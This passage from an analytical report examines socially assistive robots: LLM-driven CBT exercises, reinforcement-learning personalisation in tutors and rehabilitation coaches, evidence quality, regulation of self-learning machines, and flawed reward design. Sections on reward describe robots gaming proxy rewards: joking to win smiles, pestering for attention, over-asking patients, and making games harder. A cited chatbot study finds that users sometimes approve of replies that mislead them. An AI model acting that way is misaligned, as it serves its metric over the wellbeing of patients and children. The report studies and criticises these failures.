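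Suppose a student is worried about an exam. A website on the student's laptop shows instructions for the current step and a box for typing an answer. The software sends the answer to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, which writes a short reply. Another program turns the reply into speech. The website then sends the robot Blossom a command to speak and nod, and waits for a signal that the robot has finished before moving on.

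The developers decided in advance what each exercise contains, the order of its steps, and when the robot moves. The student's answers affect only what the robot says in reply. Its movements come from a fixed set, which suits a robot that people may want to pick up or stroke.

The website's code enforces the order of the steps, but control within a conversation is looser because it relies on written instructions that GPT-4o could fail to follow. The developers instructed the model to keep its replies short, acknowledge relevant tangents and then return to the exercise.

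Blossom does not try different actions on its user to learn which work best. GPT-4o may phrase the same reply differently on different days, but it receives no reward from the student, and the conversation does not change the model. The robot adapts only by responding to what the student has written. The students wore Fitbits that recorded their heart rates. The researchers could have built a reward from those data but used them only for research.

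OpenAI trained the model partly by RL, using people's judgements of which answers were better. This trial and error took place before any student met the robot, but training a model on what people approve of has its own risks.

### How the students responded

The laboratory had already tested the idea in an exploratory trial. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024) reports on 38 university students who did CBT exercises over 15 days. Psychological distress fell significantly among students who used the robot, and also among those who used worksheets, which don't adapt to the user. The exercises themselves may therefore account for much of the benefit.

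The robot may still have made people more willing to engage with the exercises. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) analyses the conversations of 26 students who used either a robot or a chatbot, both powered by a language model, every day for two weeks. Over time, the students with the robot became more engaged and expressed more of their feelings and judgements, while those with the chatbot did the opposite. That could help therapy, but it also raises questions about attachment and privacy.

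To prepare the DART version, Kian and colleagues held design sessions with 15 students and 15 therapists. They then ran a laboratory study with 103 students with at least mild anxiety, whose average age was 22. Each student did three exercises alone in a room with Blossom and a laptop. The first was a conversation with the language model. The other two were physical or grounding exercises, such as slow breathing or naming things they could see and hear.

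By the end, the students' stress had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations and their negative feelings by about 1.5, which are very large effects for a 90-minute visit. They rated the system's usability 79 out of 100 on a standard scale.

The study had no control group, and Kian and colleagues point out that students may have relaxed simply because time passed or they got used to the laboratory. The language model's effect is also hard to judge because the conversation always came before the breathing and grounding exercises. Stress fell after the conversation and fell further after the exercises, which didn't need a language model. A comparison with the same exercises on a website would have shown whether Blossom added anything.

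Four women aged 23 to 27 then took the robot home for six weeks, with four exercises to do each week. All of them finished, and each received a $250 gift card for completing the study and returning the equipment.

All of them had technical problems. Blossom sometimes failed to turn on or connect, or stopped in the middle of speaking. The website lost session data and marked finished exercises as incomplete, and some participants had to start again or retype what they had written about their worries, which was unpleasant, though not dangerous.

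The average usability score was 87.5 at home, even higher than in the laboratory. However, only three of the four women filled in the questionnaire, and they did so two weeks into the study.

Kian and colleagues' main safety measure was to screen volunteers for suicide risk with a standard scale and exclude those at higher risk. The laboratory study excluded anyone at moderate or high risk, and the home study excluded anyone whose answers indicated current risk. Excluded students received information about support and a referral to the university's counselling service. The website also displayed sources of help, and the researchers encrypted the data and restricted access to them.

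Those precautions are sensible for a trial, but a robot sold to the public would not have researchers to screen its users. The trial included only students with some anxiety and no sign of serious suicide risk, so it did not test the robot in the conversations where a bad reply would do the most harm. The paper also doesn't describe any independent check on GPT-4o's replies before Blossom speaks them.

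### What the law requires when a robot changes

European and US rules allow machines that keep learning, but they generally call for the manufacturer to describe in advance how the machine may change. This is easier for a robot with fixed behaviour.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation addresses learning machines most directly. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the 2006 Machinery Directive still governs. The new regulation covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the intended way. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.

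An independent body has to assess a machine-learning system of this kind if it performs a safety function. A feeding robot that learned when to stop its arm to avoid hitting someone's face would probably need an assessment, but a robot tutor that learned which jokes a child likes would not need one for that reason. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to keep learning out of the parts of the robot that prevent injury.

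The EU AI Act of 2024 works in a similar way. It classes AI as high-risk in several situations, including when the AI is a safety component of a machine or medical device that needs an outside assessment. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

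The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore take the dates from the current text of the act, not the 2024 version.

Some of the act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One covers AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Another covers AI that infers emotions from people's faces or voices in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This second prohibition could affect a classroom robot that uses children's smiles as its reward, but it would not affect one that adjusts difficulty by counting correct answers.

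Medical-device rules may also apply, depending on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. A robot sold to treat anxiety is much more likely to count as a medical device than one sold as a companion. In the EU, an outside body must approve changes to higher-risk devices if those changes could affect safety or performance.

The United States has a more flexible arrangement. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

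A plan for a learning robot such as the physiotherapy coach ARI could limit how far the robot may depart from its tested policy. It could also require a test on recorded sessions before each update, and a return to the old policy if patients reported more pain. Such a plan suits narrow adjustments, but it would be very hard to write one for a robot that might learn anything its user happened to reward.

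ISO 13482 is a voluntary international safety standard. Its 2014 version covers personal care robots that carry people, assist them physically or do household tasks, but excludes medical devices. It deals mainly with physical hazards but also covers harm from a robot's wrong decisions. ISO has prepared a revision that covers service robots in general.

The most recent government position in England is *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education published with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November. It covers social care for children and adults, and is mainly for local authorities. The guidance is non-statutory, so it does not create a new approval process for robots. It sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement,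 *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The announcement's examples are tools for office work, such as transcribing notes and searching case histories.

Separate advice for care providers, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026), says there is only limited evidence that generative AI can create "truly personalised care plans". A member of staff has to review any plan it produces. This matters for robots because the case against trial and error depends partly on the claim that a language model can personalise help well enough from a description of the user.

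The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, encourages the use of new technology where it benefits people and makes services more effective and efficient (*Artificial intelligence in health and social care*).

### People whom fixed behaviour does not fit

A robot that behaves predictably can still repeat the same mistake with the same person. If it follows a fixed rule and gives a child games that are too hard on Monday, it may well do so again on Tuesday. A learning robot at least has a way to detect that its usual approach is failing, provided that the reward reflects the failure.

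Rules written with an expert can also fail this way. Winkle and colleagues' rule-based gym robot coached two people almost identically, although the instructor who helped write its rules thought the two people needed different approaches.

Fixed content also runs out. Scassellati and colleagues wrote Jibo's stories and responses beforehand, and they say this would not work well over a longer period. If a robot supported a child for years, someone would have to keep writing and checking new material. Their personalisation was also limited to difficulty, so Jibo could give a child a harder game but could not discover that the child would learn more from a different kind of game or a quieter voice.

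Designers often overlook people who differ from the users they had in mind. All the children in the Jibo study had a non-verbal IQ of at least 70. One child was so sensitive to light that the robot had to work in a dimmed room, where its cameras worked less well. Blossom accepted only typed answers in the DART trials, and one student said speech input would make it more accessible to older and disabled people. Kian and colleagues have since added it.

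Some of these failures have nothing to do with RL. If Blossom had no way to receive speech, trial and error could not have taught it to hear a student. Developers can fix a problem like this by consulting a wider range of people and updating the robot after testing. The developers do the learning, and the robot stays the same between updates. For a problem that affects many users, this seems better than making each robot discover it separately. It works less well for a problem that matters to only one person, because the developers may never hear about it.

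### How far anyone can check a language model

Language models are more flexible than written rules, but they lack much of the predictability that made rules attractive. A therapist could check ARI's policy one situation at a time, but nobody could check every conversation a language model might have. Even if a student had only ten possible answers at each of eight turns, there would be 100 million possible conversations.

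Developers therefore have to rely on samples, and detecting rare failures requires large ones. Suppose that none of the 103 students in the DART laboratory study received a harmful reply in their conversation with the language model. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. To bring that upper limit down to one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a harmful reply. The people in those conversations would also have to resemble future users, including those the trial screened out.

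If a robot uses a model that runs on another company's computers, that company may update or withdraw it. The robot's developers can often choose a fixed version, but only while the company still offers it. After such a change, even a robot that has never learned from its user could behave differently from one day to the next, and tests of the old model would be weak evidence of how the new one behaves. Families noticed the fault caused by Jibo's missing software library, but a change in how a model responds to a distressed person might be much harder to spot.

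A language model still differs from a robot that explores. Blossom never tries a harsher reply just to find out how a student will react, and the fixed exercise limits the harm a bad reply can do. A model that also decided how hard a patient should exercise would need much stricter checks than one that only commented on the patient's effort.

Developers could reduce the risk further by having the model select only from replies that therapists have written and approved before anyone uses the robot. The model might still pick an unsuitable reply, but it could not generate a dangerous new one. The conversation would probably be worse. In the DART design sessions, some participants found scripted replies rigid and repetitive, and the developers revised their instructions to GPT-4o to make its replies sound more natural.

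## How much interaction learning takes, and whether users benefit

Clabaugh and colleagues placed Kiwi, a robot tutor, in the homes of autistic children. Kiwi had 50 combinations of game and level to learn about. Trying each one five times would take 250 games, or about 19 sessions at about 13 games a session. The average child completed only 14 sessions in six weeks.

Five tries are also too few to compare options reliably. Suppose a child succeeds 80% of the time at one level and 60% at another. After five games at each, the easier level has only a 64% chance of showing the higher success rate. After 20 games at each, the chance is about 89%, but 50 combinations would then take 1,000 games, or 77 sessions. These figures are rough, because a learning algorithm can drop a clearly bad option early and spend its tries on the others.

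The physiotherapy coach ARI needed far more practice. Bettosi and colleagues trained it for 5,555 simulated sessions. Their sessions with therapists lasted 14 minutes on average, so the same training with real patients would take about 1,300 hours, or 15 years of daily sessions with one patient.

### What each extra variable costs

Each variable that developers add multiplies the number of states. ARI already has 648 states, and recording whether the patient was in pain would double that to 1,296.

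If Kiwi had recorded whether the child was tired, it would have had 100 combinations to try, and trying each five times would have taken about 38 sessions. If it had also distinguished three moods, it would have needed about 115 sessions. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person produce 1,024 states.

The number of sessions needed also depends on how often the robot makes a choice. Kiwi chose a level once per game, while a storytelling robot described below treated every sentence as a separate action and so took about 59 actions a session. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot called ARIO that learned how each person preferred to be interrupted while reading. It had six ways of getting someone's attention, and its policy settled after two hours of interaction, which is quick for a household robot but a long time for a person to be interrupted.

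### Learning from less interaction

The simplest remedy is to give the robot less to learn. Clabaugh and colleagues cite a robot by Conn and colleagues that adapted quickly, but it had only three behaviours. A small state space also limits how well a robot can adapt. If a child wants encouragement when frustrated and silence when concentrating, a robot that can't tell these states apart will learn a compromise that suits neither.

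Developers can also split a large problem into smaller ones. Brian 2.0, a robot that helped people play a memory card game, used a hierarchical method called MAXQ. A high-level controller chooses a subtask, and a separate policy carries it out. The value of a choice has two parts:

Q(task, state, subtask) = V(subtask, state) + C(task, state, subtask)

V is the reward the robot expects while it carries out the subtask, and C is the reward it expects afterwards, until the whole task ends. The robot has less to learn because each subtask can ignore the variables it doesn't need.

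Suppose a card-game robot distinguishes 16 game situations and four moods, and can choose from five hints and five calming remarks. A single table needs 16 × 4 × 10 = 640 values. If the hints depend only on the game and the remarks only on the mood, the two subtasks need 80 and 20 values. Choosing between the subtasks in each of the 64 states takes another 128, for a total of 228. But this robot can never learn that a frustrated player needs a stronger hint, so designers have to know in advance which variables they can safely separate.

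Akalin and Loutfi report that Brian's developers also trained it in two stages. It first practised on a simulated user built from interactions with ten people. It then adjusted to each real player using the state of the game and readings from a heart-rate sensor clipped to the ear. An action counted as successful if the player went from stressed to stress-free. We can't tell from this description how much of the saving came from MAXQ and how much from the simulator.

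Demonstrations give the robot a better starting point. Moro and colleagues built Casper, a tea-making robot for people with dementia. Starting from demonstrations made Casper learn faster than Q-learning alone, and the tea took fewer steps to make. At each stage of making tea, Casper tracked 25 combinations of the user's mental state (focused, distracted, apathetic, having a memory lapse or showing poor judgement) and behaviour (completing a step, doing nothing, repeating a step, making a mistake or refusing to continue).

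Someone has to provide those demonstrations, and Casper can choose only from the behaviours it has been shown. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning also tests only how efficiently the robot learns, not whether a person with dementia would do just as well with a fixed series of prompts.

A robot can also learn a model that predicts how its user will respond to each action, then practise on the model instead of the person. This makes better use of each interaction but adds no new information about the user. Ten thousand practice runs on a model built from 40 exercises with a patient still reflect only those 40 exercises. If the model is wrong about how the patient reacts to fatigue, the robot will practise the same mistake thousands of times.

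Akalin and Loutfi describe a system by Martins and colleagues that gave the robot extra reward for actions whose effects it couldn't yet predict. This should improve the model faster, but it also makes the robot more likely to experiment on the user.

### Borrowing experience from other users

Robots can save time by sharing data. *SCH INT TAILORED Training for Independent Living through Observant Robots and Design* (2021) describes a project on robots for adults with mild cognitive impairment. The researchers treated preference learning as a bandit problem with several users at once. Each robot learns about its own user but also uses rewards from the other users, on the assumption that people respond in similar ways.

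In its summary of research on a therapy robot, *Learning based personalization of robot behavior for robot assisted therapy*, the robotics company LuxAI reports that transferring a policy from one group of users to another made learning significantly faster. The researchers tried their learned policies with only six people, so this is better evidence about the speed of learning than about its value to users.

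Sharing data between users works badly for unusual users. Suppose other patients complete a hard exercise 70% of the time, but a new patient completes it only 30% of the time. If the robot gives the other patients' data the same weight as 20 tries by the new patient, its estimate after ten tries and three successes is (14 + 3) / 30, or 57%. After 40 tries and 12 successes, it is still 43%. A good algorithm would reduce the weight of the other patients' data once the new patient's results proved different, but the patient would have to fail some tries first.

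### Users who change

Even data from the right person can become misleading as that person changes. Suppose a stroke patient completes a hard exercise 25% of the time at first and 75% a few weeks later. A robot that has 20 old results and weights all results equally will estimate about 42% after ten new tries. Q-learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 gives more weight to recent results. If its estimate starts at 25%, it will reach about 58% on average after the same ten tries. With a rate of 0.5, the average estimate would pass 60% after two tries, but a single failure would then halve the estimate.

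The robot may not even collect those ten new tries. If it learned to avoid hard exercises while the patient was weak, it will now choose them only when it explores. At the exploration rate in the first coaching example, ten tries would again take about 200 choices, so the patient could still be doing easy exercises weeks after recovering.

Developers can keep the robot exploring, but then it never stops experimenting on the user. They can also add the patient's stage of recovery to the state, but this again multiplies the number of situations the robot must learn to handle.

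A better solution, where possible, is to define actions relative to the user's current ability. The storytelling robot did this by classifying sentences as below, at or above the child's current level of grammar. It also kept a list of words the child was likely to know and added any that the child used. A child who responds well to sentences slightly above her level may continue to do so as she improves, although those sentences become harder.

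### A Spanish tutor that learned how to react

Both of the main controlled comparisons used Tega, a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) tested whether Tega could learn how to react to a child's mood. Over two months, children aged 3 to 5 left their preschool activities for short sessions playing a Spanish vocabulary game with Tega on a tablet. A cartoon toucan taught the words, and the robot offered help and emotional support.

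The robot distinguished 24 states, based on the child's expression, whether the child was using the tablet, and whether the last answer was correct. It had seven possible reactions, from excitement to yawning, including no reaction at all. This makes 168 combinations. Facial analysis software supplied the reward:

R = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

Valence measures how positive the child's expression looks, from −100 to 100, and engagement runs from 0 to 100. The robot learned by SARSA. The comparison robot kept the starting policy, which mostly mirrored the child's mood but leaned towards negative reactions when the child was wrong or distracted.

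The analysis covers 18 of the 34 children who took part, nine in each group. The researchers left out seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions.

Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one (p = 0.025), but the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. The team had also decided to compare valence after finding that the robot's gestures and expressions rarely affected engagement. Only the yawn had a significant effect, and it lowered engagement. The robot therefore had little influence, at least through its gestures, on engagement, which carried the most weight in the reward.

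The difference in valence may have come from the fixed robot's negative reactions rather than from the other robot learning what suited each child. Those reactions could have made children less cheerful over time, so almost any departure from them would have helped. The learning robot departed from them often, because it chose at random 75% of the time in the first session and 25% of the time from the third onwards. A third group with a robot that always chose at random would have tested this explanation.

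Gordon and colleagues report that the policy had not settled after seven sessions. Their paper does not support Clabaugh and colleagues' statement that, in this study, RL adapted successfully in an average of three sessions out of seven. The robot also learned almost nothing about how to respond to unhappy children, because it never detected a sustained negative mood. A robot that learns only from its own user may have hardly any data for rare but important situations like this.

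The children learned some Spanish, especially the words the game repeated most often. Gordon and colleagues did not compare word learning between the two groups, so the study provides no evidence that the adaptive reactions helped children learn.

### A storyteller that chose its books

The later study has the strongest evidence of benefit. *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) reports on 67 children aged 4 to 6 in three schools near Boston, who were bilingual or learning English. A version of the robot Tega told 44 of them stories from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions about each story and invited the child to retell it.

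The team divided the children into three groups with similar ages and language scores. One group of 22 had a robot that used Q-learning to choose books. Another 22 had the same robot with a fixed sequence of books, and two of these children later moved abroad. The remaining 23 took the tests but had no robot. Children with a robot had six to eight weekly sessions.

The robot's state combined five kinds of response to its questions with four levels of facial expressiveness, giving 20 states. Its six actions combined familiar or unfamiliar vocabulary with three levels of grammar, so it had 120 state-action pairs to learn. Half of the reward measured engagement, and the other half measured the language the child used when retelling the story. The language part was 100 if the child reused a phrase with unfamiliar vocabulary and grammar at or above her level, and −100 if she reused none of the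 robot's phrases.

All the children with a robot heard four books that contained 25 unfamiliar words, such as "donned" and "clamor". Afterwards, each child had to choose the right picture out of four for each word:

| Group | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Learning robot | 74% | 51% |
| Fixed robot | 75% | 61% |
| No robot | 79% | 75% |

The learning robot's advantage over the fixed one was 0.69 standard deviations, which was statistically significant (p = 0.028). A child who knew none of the words would get about 75% wrong by guessing. If children guessed whenever they didn't know a word, the final scores correspond to knowing about eight words with the learning robot, five with the fixed robot and none without a robot.

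This is much better evidence than a rise in smiles because the picture test was separate from the reward and the two robots differed only in how they selected stories. However, the test covered only words from those stories. Park and colleagues also used a standard vocabulary test and recorded children's own narratives, but they do not compare the groups' progress on either. They mention better use of grammar in the abstract, but the results include no figures to support it.

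### Whether Q-learning made the difference

The learning robot had a record of the words and grammar each child had used, updated after every retelling, and the fixed robot did not use this information. A simple rule, such as choosing the book with the most sentences slightly above the child's level, could have used the same record without trial and error.

*Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* describes an earlier eight-week study in which a robot told half the children stories matched in complexity to each child's ability. If Park and colleagues had included a robot like that, we could learn much more from their results about the value of Q-learning.

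The robot may not have learned much about each child. It collected about 423 examples per child, or fewer than four for each combination of state and action, and its policy had not settled by the end. Park and colleagues point out that the policies became very different from one another. On average, two children's policies agreed on the best action in 21% of states. But two policies that picked one of six actions at random would agree in about 17%, so the differences could be mostly noise.

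The evidence on engagement is mixed too. Children with the learning robot had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, but this was already true during the opening conversation, which was designed to be the same in both groups. They may have been looking forward to the story, or the groups may have differed for some other reason. The children with the learning robot also leaned both towards it and away from it more often.

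Better content might have helped as much as personalisation. Park and colleagues compare their results with a study by Collins, in which a person read stories to young English learners. The children's error rate was 68% when the reader didn't explain the target words and 53% when the reader did, a bigger difference than the one between the two robots. The comparison is rough because the studies had different schedules and children, but a robot with a fixed set of books could easily explain the words.

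### A chess companion and random empathy

Leite, Castellano and colleagues compared a bandit with random choice. Their robot, iCat, played chess with children and used the bandit to choose how to support them. According to Akalin and Loutfi, the bandit's reward was the change in the probability that the child was in a positive mood, as estimated from smiles, gaze and the state of the game.

Clabaugh and colleagues report that this robot trained during a 15-minute interaction and adapted no better than one that chose its empathetic responses at random. Their account is second-hand, but the result is easy to believe. If a robot offered support once a minute and had five ways to do it, it could try each only three times. The result is weak evidence of what the robot could have learned in a month.

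A supportive robot may be pleasant without learning anything. In *iCat, the chess player* (2008), Pereira, Martinho and colleagues found that people enjoyed chess more against the physical iCat than against a version on a screen. *Affect-Aware Student Models for Robot Tutors* (2016) reports stronger signs of engagement and enjoyment in children who played a learning game with a robot than in those who had only a tablet. If a learning robot is rewarded when children smile, much of that reward may therefore come from its presence.

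### Reward, enjoyment and benefit

Researchers often claim together that a robot's reward rose, that people liked the robot, and that people were better off, but each can be true without the others. A robot tutor rewarded for smiles could increase its reward by telling more jokes and teaching less. In the SPARC study, children played the food-chain game better with an active robot but did not measurably learn more.

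Neither Gordon and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report whether their robots' total reward rose. They measure how far each policy moved from its starting point, but a policy also moves when it learns from noise. Valence, which rose in the Spanish study, is only part of the reward. The word test in the storytelling study is direct evidence of a narrow benefit to the children.

Akalin and Loutfi's survey sorts evaluations by whether they cover the algorithm, the user's experience, or both. It has no separate category for lasting benefit to the user. This reflects the field's priorities, which do not seem to have changed much. There seems to be no meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 that compares learning robots with otherwise identical robots that don't learn. Coroiu and colleagues found in their 2026 review that even studies measuring effects on both the robot and the person are scarce.

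### A trial of learning itself

Comparing a learning robot with no robot tests everything at once, including the novelty of the robot, the games or stories, and the attention of the researchers. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers could assign people at random to four groups:

- a robot that learns by RL
- the same robot with a simple written rule, such as raising the difficulty after a score above 75%
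- the same robot repeating the choices that the learning robot made for someone else
- the usual teaching or care, without a robot

A robot that repeats the choices made for another user would offer the same variety and average difficulty as the learning robot, but would not adapt to the person using it. If people did just as well with it, personal adaptation could not explain the benefit. Comparing the learning robot with one that follows a written rule would show whether RL is worth the extra interaction, and comparing it with no robot would show whether the robot is worth having.

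The trial would have to last long enough for the robot to learn. If Kiwi needs 19 sessions to try everything five times, an eight-session trial would mostly measure the effects of exploration. Researchers should report early and late sessions separately, because a robot could help people in its second month even if it didn't in its first. An assessor who doesn't know which group each person is in should test a skill that matters outside the sessions, and test it again some months after the robot is removed.

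Such a trial would also need many people. It would need about 34 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the storytelling study, and about 175 per group for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which could still be worthwhile. With groups of 20 and 22 children, Park and colleagues could get a statistically significant result only if the observed difference was at least about 0.62 standard deviations, so a study of that size will either miss a modest benefit or exaggerate it.

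Four groups of 175 would require 700 people, probably more than a team working with autistic children or people with dementia could recruit. The team could instead choose at random, each week, whether each person's robot learns or follows a rule. This would work well for measuring immediate effects, such as how many exercises a patient completes or whether someone makes tea without a mistake, but less well for skills like counting, which carry over from one week to the next.

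## Whether a reward can represent the user's good

Comfort, recovery and learning change too slowly to serve as a robot's reward, and they are hard to measure. Researchers can test a child's vocabulary or a patient's shoulder months after the robot has left, but the robot needs its reward within seconds or minutes, while it can still link the result to something it did. Developers therefore reward quicker signals that usually accompany these outcomes, such as smiles or completed exercises.

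The algorithm reinforces whatever behavior raises the reward, whether or not it helps the person. A better algorithm only does this sooner. Researchers call a reward misspecified when it differs from what the designer really wants. According to Akalin and Loutfi, roboticists call this problem the "curse of goal specification".

### Engagement, smiles, scores and approval

Engagement is a popular reward because a camera can estimate it continuously without bothering the user. In *Socially-aware reinforcement learning for personalized human-robot interaction* (Ritschel, 2018), a robot describes characters from "Alice in Wonderland" and learns how extroverted to sound. It estimates the listener's engagement from posture and video, and treats a rise as a reward and a fall as a punishment. Ritschel left open whether engagement was a sensible reward for storytelling.

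One problem is that engagement is an outside observer's judgement. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who counts as highly engaged because they keep eye contact with a robot, but who feels uncomfortable or frustrated.

A robot can also get attention by demanding it. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, asked 32 people to prepare a tray for a patient in a simulated hospital, once with each of two versions of a robot, neither of which learned. One followed people around, kept offering help, and told anyone who spoke with their back turned that it would appreciate being looked at. The other came over only when someone asked for help or seemed to need it.

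People rated their own engagement almost the same with the insistent robot (3.64) as with the other (3.57), but they found the insistent one clearly more intrusive (2.88 against 1.91 on a five-point scale). If the reward had been based on how long people faced the robot, the insistent behaviour would probably have earned more of it.

However, intrusion is not always harmful. Fourteen people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the other and three had no preference. Some of those who liked the insistent robot said it was better company. A robot rewarded for attention receives the same reward for the same attention, whether the person welcomes its company or feels pestered.

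Smiles have similar problems. People smile out of politeness or embarrassment, and they frown when they concentrate. A coach that learned from smiles could therefore steer a patient away from the difficult exercises that would help most.

Task scores depend on what the sensors measure, even though they look more objective. The physiotherapy coach ARI counts repetitions by detecting peaks in the patient's arm movement. A tired patient who lifts the arm only half as high may still produce a peak, so the score could stay the same while the exercise gets worse. Bettosi and colleagues suggest measuring range of motion as well. A task reward can also favour the wrong task, as when the tutor Kiwi received more reward for harder levels at which children failed more often.

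The remaining option is to ask people. Song and colleagues did this with their shopping-mall robot, Sota, but had to set the success threshold at 6 out of 7 because visitors rate robots so generously. With a threshold of 5, most conversations would have counted as successes.

Their results also depended heavily on how success was defined. When the robot was rewarded for conversations of at least two turns, speaking fast and in detail worked best, succeeding in 70 of 117 conversations. When it was rewarded for conversations that ended with thanks or a goodbye, the same style failed all eight times the robot tried it. Eight is a small sample, but the average success rate under that definition was 36%, so eight failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Perhaps visitors kept talking because they had not understood the answer.

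People may also approve of something they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 were severe cases. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

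*Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session favour immediate soothing over long-term well-being. Patients' ratings of an exercise coach at the end of a session have the same problem, because the patients are tired and have not yet felt any benefit.

### A physiotherapy reward that favours asking for too much

ARI's reward deals with some of these problems by combining a task score with the patient's own view. Before Bettosi and colleagues rescale it to lie between −1 and 1, it is:

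R = 0.8 × (repetitions done / repetitions possible)² + 0.2 × (1 − (effort − 3)² / α)

Effort is the patient's rating on the ten-point scale. The number α sets how sharply the reward falls as effort moves away from 3. The reward falls more sharply for ratings below 2 or above 8, where α is 2, than for ratings from 3 to 8, where α is 3.

Suppose a patient can manage ten repetitions. The effort ratings below are invented, because the simulator's ratings depend on the type of patient.

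| Robot asks for | Patient does | Effort | Repetition part | Effort part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 10 | 9 | 0.80 | −3.40 | −2.60 |

The reward is highest when the robot asks for exactly the right number of repetitions, and severe strain lowers it far more than any number of repetitions could raise it. But asking for two too many scores better than asking for two too few, as long as the patient rates the effort below about 5.8. If the right number is ten, a simulated patient asked for twelve stops at ten, so the repetition part of the reward is not reduced, whereas asking for eight reduces it by 36%.

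Whether this is wrong depends on the patient. Someone rebuilding strength may benefit from a request slightly beyond their reach, while for someone with a painful shoulder, asking for too little is the safer error. This is a clinical question, but the formula applies the same answer to every patient, although according to the paper developers can adjust the weights.

The preference matters because the robot never knows exactly what a patient can do. When one kind of error loses less reward than the other, the best policy leans towards that error. The trained policy seems to lean this way. Bettosi and colleagues report detailed results for patients who were improving, struggling or steady, each with three levels of tolerance for exertion. In all nine combinations, the robot asked on average for more than the patient could manage, by 0.01 to 1.10 repetitions. Average effort was also above the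 ideal of 3 in all nine, ranging from 3.45 to 4.66.

The robot's slow start on bad days explains some of the excess, but less of it for steady patients, whom the robot still asked for about half a repetition too many. Low performers on good days were an exception, as the robot asked them for too few. The team could test whether the reward causes the excess by retraining the robot with one that penalises asking for too many and too few repetitions equally. The excess is small, but it would recur in most sets of most sessions.

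The formula could cause more trouble if ARI went on learning with real patients. The robot would then have to estimate how many repetitions a patient can do, perhaps from the exercise plan. If the plan were ten repetitions and the robot pushed the patient to do twelve, at an effort of 5, the repetition part would be 0.8 × 1.2² = 1.15 and the total 1.09, which is more than the robot receives for a perfect set. The fault cannot appear in the simulator, where patients never exceed their limit. Developers could fix it by capping the fraction at 1.

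The effort rating is also easy to get wrong. The language model that converts patients' answers into ratings scores "That felt fine" as a 3, the ideal effort. The robot therefore earns the full reward of 1.00 if a stoical patient gives that answer after a request for twelve. On average the model rated effort higher than an experienced physiotherapist did, at 3.64 against 3.06, so it tends towards caution. But even small errors can change the reward considerably. If the true effort is 5, the robot earns 0.93 when the model rates it 4 and only 0.40 when the model rates it 6. Bettosi and colleagues call these ratings unreliable as the only sign of how hard an exercise is.

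### A draughts reward that favours a losing player

The draughts-playing robot of Chu and colleagues calculates its reward from two scores:

R = (game score + 2 × emotion score) / 3

Emotion score = face × (1 − e⁻ⁿ)

The game score is 1 when the user is losing and −1 when winning. Face is 1 for a happy expression and −1 for an angry one. A wristband measures how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating, and n is the number of peaks in that signal. The team uses the peaks to measure how strong the emotion is.

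| User | Peaks | Emotion score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, angry | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Losing, angry | 1 | −0.63 | −0.09 |
| Losing, happy | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Winning, happy | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Winning, happy | 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The robot receives a higher reward from a losing player who looks angry but shows no peak than from a happy winner with one peak. More peaks would not reverse this, because the happy winner's reward approaches 0.33 but never exceeds it. Without a peak, the player's expression has no effect on the reward, so the robot would ignore the anger of a child who sits still.

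Chu and colleagues have a good reason to reward challenge, because they want the robot to teach people to play, and a robot rewarded only for happy faces could let them win. They say the game score encourages the robot to keep the challenge at a suitable level.

But the score rewards the robot when the player is losing, and the reward is the same whether the player is one piece behind or eight. The robot can therefore raise its reward by making the game harder. This is a poor incentive for a robot intended for students with learning difficulties, many of whom will have failed often before. The robot already calculates the difference in pieces, so its developers could encourage close games by giving the highest reward when that difference is near zero.

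### Errors in reading faces

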